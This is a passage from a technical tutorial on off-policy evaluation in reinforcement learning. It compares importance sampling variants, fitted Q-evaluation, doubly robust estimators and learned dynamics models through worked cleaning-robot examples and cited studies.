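Write π₀ for the logging policy, π for the new policy and G(τ) for the result of episode τ on the trusted measure. The designer wants the average of G over episodes that π would produce, but the log holds episodes that π₀ produced. Multiplying and dividing by the episode's probability under π₀ connects the two:

Σ p_π(τ) · G(τ) = Σ p₀(τ) · [p_π(τ) / p₀(τ)] · G(τ)

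The right-hand side is an average over the log in which each result carries a weight, the ratio in brackets. In the formula for a trajectory's probability, π and π₀ differ only in their action probabilities, so the probabilities of the starting state and the next states cancel:

w(τ) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) / π₀(aₜ|sₜ)

The probability that the episode stops also cancels, as *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* (2026) points out. The designer therefore needs only the two policies' probabilities for the logged actions. The one condition is that π₀ gives nonzero probability to every action π might take.

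Suppose there are two units of dirt and two steps. The logging robot collects or waits with equal probability, and the new policy collects with probability 0.9. The ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for collecting and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for waiting.

| Episode | Dirt removed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Collect, collect | 2 | 3.24 |
| Collect, wait | 1 | 0.36 |
| Wait, collect | 1 | 0.36 |
| Wait, wait | 0 | 0.04 |

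If the log contains each episode once, the weighted results sum to 7.2 and average 1.8, exactly what the new policy would remove on average.

### Ordinary, per-decision and weighted forms

Real logs are rarely so well balanced. Suppose the four logged episodes are "collect, collect" twice, "collect, wait" once and "wait, wait" once. *Ordinary* IS, the plain average of w·G, gives 3.33 units, which is more dirt than the room contains. The estimator is unbiased, so its average over all possible logs is correct, but the estimate from a single log can be far off.

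Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, introduced a version that splits the result into its separate rewards. An action can't affect a reward that came before it, so *per-decision* IS multiplies the reward at step t only by the ratios up to step t:

average over episodes of Σₜ γᵗ · rₜ · (ρ₀ · ρ₁ · … · ρₜ)

where ρₜ is the ratio at step t. This form is also unbiased, and it gives 2.97 on the unbalanced log.

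*Weighted* IS divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes:

Σ w·G / Σ w

Weighted IS gives 1.94. An unusually large weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the estimate always lies between the lowest and highest logged results. However, the estimate is biased. With a single logged episode, the weight cancels and the estimate is that episode's result, whatever the new policy is. The bias disappears as the log grows, and Precup and colleagues note that weighted IS is often faster and more stable in practice. A designer can also normalise the per-decision form, for example by dividing each step's weighted rewards by the sum of that step's weights, which gives 1.91 here.

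In this example, a single episode's contribution has a variance of 7.3 under ordinary IS and 4.0 under per-decision IS. Running the new policy would give a variance of 0.18. Even with only two steps, ordinary IS therefore needs about 41 times as many episodes as running the new policy for the same precision, and per-decision IS needs about 22 times as many.

Per-decision weighting helps only if some rewards arrive before the last step. The cleaning robot's trusted measure is zero until the last step, and the last reward is multiplied by the ratios from every step, so the per-decision and ordinary estimates would be identical. The designer can instead use candidate C's undiscounted rewards, which rank policies the same way as the trusted measure and mostly arrive before the last step.

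### What one set of weights can value

Calculating the weights doesn't require the reward, so once the designer has them for one policy, they can use the same weights to estimate that policy's result on the trusted measure, its return under candidates A, B and C, and how often it would empty its bin.

This saves less work than it seems to, because training on each candidate produces a different policy, and each policy needs its own weights.

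### Long episodes

Suppose a robot passes H junctions in each episode. The logging policy turns left or right with equal probability, and the new policy always turns left. Any episode with a right turn has weight zero. An episode with only left turns has probability 2⁻ᴴ under the logging policy and weight 2ᴴ.

| Junctions | Usable episodes expected in a log of 10,000 | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
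| 5 | 313 | 32 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 0.31 | 32,768 |
| 20 | 0.0095 | 1,048,576 |

With 20 junctions, about 99 logs in 100 contain no usable episode, so ordinary IS estimates zero. The remaining log contains one, and the estimate is about 105 times that episode's result. The average over the logs is correct, but no single log gives a useful estimate.

An estimate of zero can also rank a policy too high or too low. If the trusted measure is minus the dirt left on the floor, zero is a perfect score, so a policy that the log can't evaluate ranks first. The same policy ranks last if the measure is the percentage of floor left clean. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change how weighted IS ranks policies, but its estimate is undefined (zero divided by zero) when the log has no usable episode.

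Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, prove that the other forms can have the same problem. The mean squared error of per-decision IS can be of order 2ᴴ, and weighted IS can need on the order of 2ᴴ episodes to reduce its error by a constant factor.

The variance of the weights also becomes large when the policies are more similar, but it takes more steps. Suppose the new policy turns left about 66% of the time instead of 50%, which makes the mean squared ratio 1.1 at each step. If the steps are independent, the mean squared weight after 100 steps is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. The weights still average 1, so nearly all of that is variance.

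This figure may overstate how much data the designer needs. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that the necessary number of samples is roughly e^L, where L is the average logarithm of the weight over episodes from the new policy. For the policy that turns left 66% of the time, e^L is about 160, although the theorem's margin here could be a factor of about 20 in either direction. For the policy that always turns left, e^L is exactly 2ᴴ, so the theorem does not lower the estimate.

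### Effective sample size

The effective sample size (ESS) summarises how unevenly the weights are spread:

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size (ESS) equals the number of episodes n when all weights are the same, and 1 when a single episode has all the weight. It is 2.2 in the unbalanced log of four cleaning episodes, and it equals the number of usable episodes in the junction example. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) gives an equivalent form, ESS/n = 1/(1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. By that formula, a mean squared weight of 13,800 leaves one effective episode for every 13,800 logged.

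This kind of collapse is common in medical data. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports an ESS of 1.0 out of 500 for a policy based on learned action values. One patient's record carried almost all the weight, even though the ratio at each step was capped at 20. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), which examines treatment after strokes, reports an ESS of 93.6 from 44,894 patients, with a largest weight of 9.8 × 10¹⁴. The ESS was 0.21% of the sample, which the study compares with a commonly recommended minimum of 10%.

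A standard error calculated from the same log may be small even when the estimate is far from the truth. Suppose the new policy turns left 99% of the time at each of 20 junctions, and every episode scores 1, so the policy's true value is 1. In a typical log of 10,000 episodes, two episodes with 18 left turns have weights of about 88 each, and all the others together add very little. Ordinary IS gives 0.019 with an estimated standard error of 0.012, about 80 standard errors from the truth. The log is missing the episodes that would raise both the estimate and its estimated variance. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against using this estimated variance to decide whether IS has converged.

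*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) shows that a sample can also underestimate the variance of the weights. In its example, the exact variance rises from 2.8 with 4 steps to 73,000 with 32 and 5.8 billion with 64. But the variance estimated from 100,000 simulated episodes is lower at 64 steps than at 32, because the episodes responsible for most of the variance are too rare to appear.

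Weighted IS can look even more precise. If outcomes vary across the junction log, but the two episodes that carry most of the weight both ended with a clean floor, the estimate is a clean floor with almost no spread. The ESS of about 2 shows that this estimate rests almost entirely on those two episodes.

But a high ESS doesn't prove that the log is adequate. Suppose the robot has one chance per episode to empty a full bin. The logging policy takes it once in 100,000 episodes, and the new policy takes it half the time but otherwise behaves the same. A log of 10,000 episodes has about a 90% chance of containing none in which the robot empties the bin. Every weight is then 0.5, so the ESS is the full 10,000, although half of the new policy's behaviour is missing from the log.

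The designer can detect the gap from the mean weight, which should be close to 1 but is 0.5 here. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) recommends checking the mean weight alongside the ESS and the confidence interval. The designer has to check it before normalising, because weighted IS divides the weights by their mean, so the mean of the normalised weights is always 1.

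Over a very long episode, the product of the ratios can exceed the range of numbers a computer can store. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) at first filled in values that had overflowed to infinity, which hid a flaw in its comparison across episode lengths. Adding the ratios' logarithms instead avoids much of the overflow, but it doesn't bring back the missing episodes.

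### Weighting states instead of episodes

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, named this problem the "curse of horizon" and proposed weighting single steps instead of whole episodes. Each logged reward gets the weight

[d^π(s) / d^π₀(s)] · [π(a|s) / π₀(a|s)]

The first ratio compares how often the two policies visit the state, and the second compares how likely they are to take the action there. The weight no longer contains a product over all earlier steps.

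How much this *marginalised* IS helps depends on where the turns lead. If both turns at each junction lead to the same next junction, the two policies visit every junction equally often, so the first ratio is 1 and the full weight is either 2 or 0. A log of 10,000 episodes has about 5,000 usable steps at every junction, even with H = 20. But if each sequence of turns leads to a different place, the twentieth junction could be any of 524,288 places, and the log probably contains no visits to the place the new policy would reach.

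The drawback is that the ratio of state visits is unknown and has to be estimated from the log. Liu and colleagues use the condition that, with the right weights, the weighted traffic into each state matches that state's weight. They search for weights that minimise the largest violation of this condition, as measured by any function in a chosen set. Their bound on the final estimate's error holds only if that set includes the new policy's true value function, which the designer doesn't have.

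Xie, Ma and Wang (2019), in *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling*, estimate a policy's value over episodes of fixed length H by working forward one step at a time. They start from the logged starting states, use the action ratios to estimate which states the new policy would reach after one step, and repeat from there. At each step, they combine these estimates with an estimate of the reward the new policy would get in each state. Given enough data, the mean squared error is at most proportional to H³/n, where n is the number of logged episodes. For 20 steps, H³ is 8,000, while 2ᴴ is about a million.

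These methods need each state to include everything relevant to what happens next, and the log must cover every state the new policy would reach. They suit the cleaning robot well because the dirt on the floor, the dirt in the bin and the number of steps left give only a few dozen states. If the log doesn't record how full the bin is, the method treats a full bin and an empty one as the same state, and the estimate can be wrong even though the weights look normal.

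Ordinary IS doesn't have this weakness, as long as both policies choose actions from what the log records. But adding the whole history to the state to make it complete brings back the exponential growth. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) similarly warns that when the relevant states aren't fully observed, the variance of generic methods, including doubly robust ones that combine IS with a learned value model, generally grows exponentially with the number of steps.

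### Dropping, grouping and capping ratios

In some states, the choice of action barely affects the result. Bossens and Thomas (2022), in *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling*, leave the ratios for those states out of the product. If only three of the 20 junctions matter, the largest weight falls from about a million to 8, and about 1,250 of 10,000 logged episodes are usable. Dropping ratios introduces a bias that depends on the covariance between their product and the rest of the estimate, and is zero if the two are uncorrelated.

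Bossens and Thomas identify negligible states either by estimating that covariance from the log or by building a model of the environment and looking for states where every action has nearly the same value. Both methods use the reward, so a junction may be negligible when the reward measures dirt on the floor but not when it counts collisions. The designer can no longer assume that one set of weights suits every measure.

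Another approach is to reduce the number of decisions. Guo and colleagues study policies that choose between *options*, which are routines lasting several steps. If both policies use the same routines and differ only in how often they choose them, the steps inside a routine have a ratio of 1. With 20 junctions and routines of five turns, only four ratios remain, and the worst-case variance falls from order 2²⁰ to order 2⁴. If one three-step routine has changed and occurs once per episode, only those three steps can have ratios other than 1.

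They tested the idea on a small simulated taxi task with unreliable position readings. The mean squared error of per-decision IS was about a tenth as large when policies chose routines instead of single actions. But the logging policy must also have chosen routines, because grouping the steps of an ordinary log afterwards doesn't change the probabilities of the actions in it.

The simplest remedy is to cap large weights. With ten junctions, a cap of 100 reduces the total weight of the ten or so usable episodes to about a tenth of what it should be, so the ordinary IS estimate is only about a tenth of the true value. Capping distorts estimates most for policies far from the logging policy, so it can change how the policies rank.

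*Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a stronger approximation because its sequences have 256 steps. It drops the ratios from earlier steps, uses 32 steps and keeps each step's ratio between 0.1 and 10. The researchers acknowledge that this is biased and also use human evaluation.

### When fewer ratios increase the variance

*Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2020) shows that removing ratios from the product doesn't always reduce the variance. A two-step example shows why. The first step always earns 1 and involves no choice. At the second step, turning left earns 0 and turning right earns 0.5. The logging policy chooses each with probability 0.5, and the new policy turns left with probability 0.6.

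| Second action | Ratio | Ordinary IS | Per-decision IS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1.2 | 1.2 × 1 = 1.2 | 1 + 1.2 × 0 = 1 |
| Right | 0.8 | 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 | 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.4 |

The true value is 1.2. Ordinary IS gives exactly that for every episode, while per-decision IS gives 1 or 1.4. Each reward's term varies less under per-decision weighting, but the errors in the terms no longer cancel. In one of the paper's examples, the variance rises from 0.23 for ordinary IS to 0.27 for per-decision IS and 0.32 for marginalised IS, even when marginalised IS uses the true state ratios.

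Liu, Bacon and Brunskill prove that per-decision weighting can't increase the variance if the weights are positively correlated with the weighted rewards. They expect this when the new policy favours trajectories with high rewards. A policy trained on a faulty candidate may instead favour trajectories that score low on the trusted measure, so the guarantee is least dependable for the policies the designer most wants to catch. The case for using fewer ratios is much stronger in long episodes. Under mild conditions, the variance of ordinary IS grows exponentially with the number of steps, while the variance of the per-decision and marginalised forms grows only quadratically in some cases.

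### Choosing the wrong policy

Choosing between two policies with an unbiased estimator can pick the worse one most of the time. *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection* (Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) calls a selection method fair if it is never more likely to choose a worse policy than the best one. In the paper's simplest example, one action earns 0.1 and the other earns 1. The logging policy takes the poor action 90% of the time, and the new policy always takes the good one. With a single logged record, there is a 90% chance that IS estimates the new policy's value as 0 and the logging policy's as 0.1. The other 10% of the time, it estimates the new policy's value as 10, so the estimate averages to the true value of 1. More data helps, but for a log of any size, the same failure occurs if the logging policy takes the good action rarely enough.

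This can happen even when two policies are equally far from the logging policy. Doroudi and colleagues describe a chain of ten states in which moving left earns 1 and returns the agent to the start. Moving right earns nothing until the end, where each further move right earns 10. The logging policy moves at random for 200 steps. With 1,000 logged episodes, ordinary IS has about a 60% chance of ranking a policy that nearly always moves left above one that nearly always moves right. For weighted IS, the chance is about 95%. Random behaviour rarely reaches the large rewards, so with most logged datasets the estimated value of the policy that moves right is too low.

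Episodes of different lengths cause a more systematic error. In another example, half the episodes have 2 steps and half have 80. One policy does well in the short episodes and the other in the long ones. The table gives the median estimates from 100 simulations.

| Policy | Running the policy | Ordinary IS | Weighted IS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good in short episodes | 1.39 | 0.98 | 1.98 |
| Good in long episodes | 39.52 | 0.010 | 0.020 |

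The weight of an 80-step episode is a product of 80 ratios and is almost always close to zero. Both estimates therefore reflect only the short episodes, where the better policy does badly.

Candidate rewards can produce this situation by changing when episodes end. Suppose the cleaning robot could finish early by returning to its dock. A candidate that penalizes every step would train it to dock quickly, while one that rewards a clean floor would train it to keep working. IS could rank the policy that docks early first even if it leaves dirt behind. If the measure is the negative of the amount of dirt left, ordinary IS can make the opposite error, because it pulls the estimates for long episodes towards zero, the best possible score. Adding idle steps to make all episodes equally long doesn't help, because each added step has a ratio of 1.

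Doroudi and colleagues suggest computing a separate weighted estimate for each episode length, then weighting each estimate by the share of episodes that would have that length under the new policy. If the policy doesn't affect length, the designer can use the shares in the log. Otherwise the designer has to estimate them, and Doroudi and colleagues propose doing so with the T-th root of the weight of each T-step episode, so that long and short episodes count on a similar scale. In a test where the first action changed the expected length fivefold, this method mostly chose the right policy but failed when the two policies' values were relatively close. Ordinary and weighted IS were unfair at every reward level tested.

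They also give a condition that guarantees a fair choice by ordinary IS when results can't be negative:

w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ ≤ |difference in true value| · √(2n / ln 2)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the largest possible weights for the two policies, and V₁ and V₂ are their largest possible results. Suppose the designer compares the policy that always turns left at ten junctions with the logging policy, results lie between 0 and 1, and the policies' true values differ by 0.5. The condition then requires about 1.5 million episodes. The bound is loose, so a smaller log may be enough in practice, but the algorithm does not choose a policy when the condition fails.

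## Estimating a policy's value with fitted Q-evaluation and learned models

*Fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE) avoids the long product of ratios in importance sampling (IS) by learning how much future reward the new policy would collect from each logged state and action. Another approach is to learn a model of the environment and simulate the policy in it. Both methods usually give steadier estimates than IS, but they must extrapolate where the log has no data, and the resulting errors can be hard to detect from the estimate alone.

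### The FQE algorithm

*Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) introduced fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) to check whether policies trained offline would stay within limits on quantities such as braking. FQE needs the policy π, the logged steps (s, a, r, s′) and a regression method, such as a neural network. When the designer scores a candidate reward function, r is the trusted measure's value for the step.

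1. Start with any function Q₀, for example zero everywhere.
2. For each logged step, compute the target y = r + γ · Qₖ₋₁(s′, π(s′)).
3. Fit a new function Qₖ that predicts y from s and a with the smallest average squared error.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until k reaches a chosen number K.
5. Average Q_K(s₀, π(s₀)) over the logged starting states.

If the policy is stochastic, the target averages over its actions. Unlike Q-learning, FQE doesn't take the highest estimate across actions, so it can overestimate or underestimate the policy's value. It also doesn't need the logging policy's action probabilities.

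Le and colleagues tested FQE on a small grid game and on a car-racing game in which the policy's only input is camera images. For one policy in each game, they estimated a cost with FQE, per-decision IS and two estimators that combine IS with a learned value function. FQE was about as accurate as the best of the others on the grid game and much more accurate on the racing game. They also used a single racing log of about 94,000 steps to estimate three quantities for each policy: progress around the track, braking and distance from the centre of the lane.

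FQE needs a separate regression for each quantity, whereas one set of importance weights works for all of them. A designer with forty candidates, three controls and three quantities would have to run FQE 129 times.

### Three iterations in a small room

Suppose the room has two units of dirt and the robot works for three steps. The state is the number of units on the floor (2, 1 or 0), and the rest are in the bin. Collecting fails in 20% of logged attempts and leaves the state unchanged. The log also includes waiting in every state, but never emptying the bin. The policy collects while there is dirt on the floor and then waits.

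The rewards are candidate C's, which add up to the number of units removed by the end when γ = 1. With so few states, the regression can store a separate value for each state-action pair, and the best fit for each pair is the average of its targets.

| Units on floor | Action | Q₁ | Q₂ | Q₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Collect | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.888 |
| 2 | Wait | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 1 | Collect | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.992 |
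| 1 | Wait | 0 | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| 0 | Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Q₀ is zero, so Q₁ is the average immediate reward. In the second iteration, with two units on the floor, the target is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 for a successful collection and 0.8 for a failed one, and the average target is 1.6. Each iteration adds one more step, so Q₃ covers the whole episode. The estimate is 1.888 units, exactly what the policy would remove on average. FQE can estimate this correctly even if no logged episode follows the policy from start to finish, because it combines steps from different episodes.

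An average can hide bad episodes. This policy removes both units in 89.6% of episodes, one unit in 9.6% and neither in 0.8%. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a similar iterative procedure to estimate the whole distribution of returns in *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression*. Their network takes an extra input between 0 and 1. For example, an input of 0.1 gives the return that a tenth of episodes fall below. They show that this requires no larger a sample than conventional methods need to estimate the average alone. The distribution describes how much returns vary between episodes and doesn't show how wrong the estimate might be.

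### An action missing from the log

Now change the policy so that the robot empties its bin once the floor is clean. This puts two units back on the floor, for a reward of −2. The target for collecting the last unit now includes Q₁(0, empty), but no logged step shows what emptying the bin does. A table would have no entry for it, but a neural network always outputs some number. If that number is x, the same three iterations give

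estimate = 1.888 + 0.64x

The 0.64 is the probability that the robot cleans the floor in the first two steps and so empties the bin on the third.

| Network's output for emptying the bin | Estimated units removed |
|---|---|
| −2 (correct) | 0.61 |
| 0 | 1.89 |
| 1 | 2.53 |

If the network gives emptying the same value as waiting, the policy that dumps dirt scores as well as the one that leaves the floor clean. If it outputs 1 for emptying, the dumping policy scores higher, and the estimate exceeds the amount of dirt in the room. A reader can tell that such an estimate is wrong because it is impossible, but would have no obvious reason to question an estimate of 1.89.

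This error is a bias caused by distribution shift. A thousand times as much data from the same logging policy would determine the 1.888 and the 0.64 more precisely but wouldn't determine x, so the calculated standard error could shrink while the estimate stayed just as wrong. The designer can train several networks from different starting weights and see whether their estimates differ, although networks of the same design may all produce the same wrong value.

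The error can be larger in longer episodes. Q is the expected return from the current step to the end of the episode, so when the policy takes an unlogged action, the network extrapolates the value of the entire rest of the episode. Policies from pessimistic offline training are less affected because they mostly avoid unlogged actions.

### When FQE is accurate

One of the two conditions that the standard guarantees for FQE need is good coverage of the policy, meaning that d^π(s,a)/μ(s,a) stays small. Le and colleagues make the stronger assumption that this ratio is bounded for any sequence of policies.

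The second condition concerns F, the set of functions that the regression can produce. One exact update turns a function f into

(T^π f)(s,a) = E[r + γ · f(s′, π(s′))]

F must be closed under this update, meaning that T^π f is in F whenever f is. This condition, called *Bellman completeness*, ensures that the regression can represent the correct result of each iteration, whatever function the previous one produced. *Realizability* is weaker and requires only that F contain the policy's true value function. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, note that realizability is often not enough in RL, which may surprise readers because it usually is enough in ordinary regression.

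FQE can fail without closure, even when F contains the true value function. For example, a broken robot can't collect any dirt, so every reward and every true value is zero. The floor starts with one unit of dirt, somebody drops another, and it then stays at two units. The log contains the one-unit and two-unit situations equally often. The regression predicts a value of θ times the number of units, which is correct when θ = 0. But with γ = 0.9, the target in both situations is 0.9 × 2θ = 1.8θ, and the best fit has a new slope of 1.08θ. Any error in the initial θ therefore grows by 8% per iteration, or about 2,200-fold after 100 iterations. John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published a similar example in 1996.

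Allowing F to represent a separate value for each situation would make it closed and solve the problem. Restricting F to the zero function would also work, so adding functions to F can make FQE worse.

Another remedy is to weight the logged steps differently. The policy spends 10% of its discounted time with one unit on the floor and 90% with two. Weighting the regression in these proportions gives a new slope of 0.92θ, so the error now shrinks. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) develops this approach. The weights have to be estimated, and one of the paper's bounds multiplies the error in the weights by the smaller of two other errors. One measures how far F is from being closed, and the other depends on how far F is from containing the true value function.

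For ordinary FQE, Le and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error in the estimate is at most

γ^(1/2) / (1−γ)^(3/2) · [√β · (2d + ε) + 2γ^(K/2) · c / (1−γ)^(1/2)]

β measures how poor the coverage is, d measures how far F is from being closed, and c is the largest possible cost of a step. More data makes ε smaller, and more iterations shrink the last term, but neither reduces d. The factor in front is 30 for γ = 0.9 and about 1,000 for γ = 0.99, so small errors matter much more when the policy's value depends on the distant future. A flexible enough network can generally make d small, but Le and colleagues say that d can't be estimated in general, so a designer can't confirm from the log that it is small.

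### When linear values need exponential data

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, prove that realizability does not guarantee sample-efficient evaluation, even with good data coverage. In their setting, the true value of every policy is a linear function of d known features, and the log covers those features as evenly as possible. Ordinary linear regression would work well for one-step episodes, but for episodes of H steps, any algorithm may need on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error.

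The example has d/2 ordinary states and one special state at each step. The policy visits only special states, none of which appear in the log. A special state's features combine those of the ordinary states. Because values are linear in the features, the special state's value must be √(d/2) times the value of taking a certain action in any ordinary state at the same step. That action leads to the next step's special state, so the factor of √(d/2) applies again at every step.

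With eight features, the factor is 2. At the last step, the ordinary states give a reward of +1 or −1 at random, with an average of either 0 or 1/1,024. Doubling over ten steps makes the policy's value either 0 or 1. To tell which, the designer has to distinguish a coin that lands heads 50.05% of the time from a fair one, which takes on the order of a million samples. With twenty steps, it takes about a trillion. FQE with linear regression also doubles its sampling error at every step.

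Unlike in the bin-emptying example, the features and the log determine the answer here, so more data helps. But the amount needed to avoid this failure quickly becomes unrealistic.

F isn't closed in the example, because updating a slightly wrong value function gives a function that isn't linear, even though updating the true one gives a linear function. If F is closed and the log covers the features well, the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with the horizon. The problem is also tractable if the data is close enough to the new policy's own behaviour that errors don't multiply much from step to step.

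*Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan, 2025) removes the need for the closure assumption. Its method requires whole episodes from a known logging policy, a log that covers what every policy would visit, and linear value functions for every policy. The number of episodes needed is then proportional to C⁵H⁷d³/ε², ignoring logarithms, where C measures coverage and ε is the allowed error. With C = 2, H = 10 and d = 8, this is about 1.6 × 10¹¹/ε², so the result is more useful for showing how the requirement grows than for deciding how many episodes to log. It also gives designers another reason to save complete episodes and action probabilities. If only the evaluated policy's value function is known to be in F, the number of episodes needed can still grow exponentially, even when whole episodes are logged.

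### Correcting a value function with logged rewards

The *doubly robust* (DR) estimator combines a learned value function with importance weights. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended it from single decisions to whole episodes. It works backwards from the end of each logged episode:

DRₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ · (rₜ + γ · DRₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ))

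Q̂ is a value function learned by FQE or another method, V̂ is its average over the policy's actions, and ρₜ is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the logged action. The first part, V̂, reduces the variance of IS because its prediction doesn't depend on which action was logged. The second part corrects the bias in Q̂ by comparing its prediction with the logged outcome. If Q̂ is zero everywhere, the formula becomes per-decision IS.

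In the previous section's two-step example, the logging robot collects or waits with equal probability, and the new policy collects 90% of the time. The following estimators all average 1.8 units, the correct value, but their variances differ.

| Estimator | Variance for one episode |
|---|---|
| Per-decision IS | 4.0 |
| DR with Q̂ at half the true values | 1.0 |
| DR with exact Q̂ | 0 |

Even a poor value function removes three quarters of the variance here. DR remains unbiased only if the action ratios are correct and the designer did not train the policy or Q̂ on the episodes used for the estimate. Jiang and Li suggest splitting the log. One half can train both the policy and Q̂, leaving the other for the estimate.

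The variance reaches zero only because the robot's actions are the only source of randomness. DR doesn't remove variance from random rewards and transitions. If the outcome after twenty junctions is partly random, DR still multiplies the random part by all twenty ratios, even with a perfect Q̂.

Tang, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation*, combine a value function with estimated ratios of state visits, which avoids the long product. With unlimited data, their estimator's bias is

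average over logged states of (error in the weight) × (error in the value function)

The value function's error here is the difference between the two sides of its update equation. Suppose the weights are wrong by 2 in a tenth of the logged states, the value function's error in those states is 0.5, and both are correct elsewhere. The bias is then 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If either error were zero, the bias would be zero, which is why the method is called doubly robust.

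In practice, the two errors are likely to be large in the same places, because both estimates depend on having enough data. The missing bin-emptying action is an extreme case. When the floor is clean, the logged action is always to wait. The new policy never waits there, so the ratio is zero and the correction disappears, leaving only the network's guess, x. The DR estimate averages 1.888 + 0.64x, the same wrong answer as FQE.

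### Simulating the policy in a learned model

A designer can also train a model to predict the next state and reward from the current state and action, then run the policy in the model. *Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Zhang, Paine and colleagues, 2021) describes this procedure. Each simulated episode begins from a starting state in the log. The policy chooses an action, the model generates the next state and reward, and this repeats until the episode ends. The estimate of the policy's value is the average total reward over many episodes.

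Their model generates rewards as well as states, but a designer who has code for the rewards can apply it to the simulated steps instead. The designer can then use the same episodes to estimate the policy's return under any candidate reward function, its result on the trusted measure, and the number of times the policy empties the bin. The model has to predict every variable the code uses, including how full the bin is.

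One trained model can serve all forty candidates, because it depends on neither the reward nor the policy. Each candidate's policy needs new simulations, but the model doesn't need retraining. A person can also look through the simulated episodes and notice that the robot keeps emptying its bin, which is harder to see from a single FQE score.

Many models predict each variable separately, which can produce impossible combinations. In the small room, a successful collection moves one unit from the floor to the bin, and a failed one changes nothing. A model that predicts the floor and the bin independently, each with an 80% chance of changing, removes a unit from the floor without adding it to the bin in 16% of simulated attempts, and adds a unit to the bin without removing one from the floor in another 16%. Zhang and colleagues' *autoregressive* model predicts one variable at a time, using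 its earlier predictions to make each new one. On nine simulated control tasks, it predicted held-out steps better than the usual type of model and gave more accurate value estimates than earlier OPE methods.

The models that best fitted held-out steps generally gave accurate value estimates, although fit was a weaker guide to accuracy among the poorer models. A designer can measure this fit without running any policy. But the held-out steps come from the logging policy, so a good fit doesn't show whether a model is accurate for actions missing from the log.

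Longer simulations are also more prone to *compounding error*. The model predicts each step from its previous prediction, so a small mistake can lead to a state unlike any in the log, where the model makes larger mistakes. If each step independently has a 1% chance of a serious error, about 37% of 100-step episodes have no serious errors, compared with 0.04% of 768-step episodes.

The estimates can also change with the network's random starting weights. *Variational Latent Branching Model for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Gao, Gao et al., 2023) addresses this weakness by combining the predictions of several networks at each step. Its model generally did better than existing methods on 32 benchmark tasks.

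### Joining short segments

Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues (2025), in *STITCH-OPE*, limit compounding error by generating several steps at once. They use a *diffusion model*, a network that turns random noise into realistic data by removing the noise gradually. Their method, STITCH-OPE, has five steps:

1. Cut the logged episodes into short segments. Eight steps worked best in their tests.
2. Train the diffusion model to generate a segment from its first state.
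3. Steer the generation towards actions that the new policy favours and away from those that the logging policy favours.
4. Start each new segment from the last state of the previous one until the episode is complete.
5. Calculate the rewards and average the totals over many generated episodes.

A 768-step episode has 96 segments, so the method starts a prediction from an earlier one 95 times instead of 767. Its error bound also depends on κ, the largest ratio between the two policies' action probabilities. The bound contains κ⁸, whereas a comparable bound for IS would contain κ⁷⁶⁸. If κ is 2, κ⁸ is 256 and κ⁷⁶⁸ has more than 230 digits.

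The steering in the third step follows the gradient of

α · Σ log π(a|s) − λ · Σ log π₀(a|s)

where π₀ is the logging policy. Without the second term, the generated episodes can fall back into behaviour that is common in the log but unlikely under the new policy. Giving both terms full weight can produce physically impossible episodes, so the researchers keep λ above zero but below α.

A separate network predicts rewards. On the hopper task, using the true reward instead made little difference. The diffusion model, like the simpler models, can evaluate a new policy without retraining.

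Goli and colleagues tested STITCH-OPE on three simulated robots and two simpler control tasks, and the table shows averages over all five. The error is the logarithm of the root mean squared error, so lower is better. The regrets use normalised returns.

| Measure | IS | FQE | DR | Step-by-step model | STITCH-OPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log error | −0.64 | −0.33 | −0.66 | −0.98 | −1.77 |
| Rank correlation | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
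| Regret@1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

STITCH-OPE did best in 11 of the 15 combinations of task and measure. The other methods were much less consistent. DR's rank correlation was 0.72 on a pendulum task but −0.48 on the half-cheetah, and IS had a regret of 0.98 on the pendulum. STITCH-OPE also had some weaker results, such as a regret of 0.11 on the hopper, compared with 0.04 for the step-by-step model.

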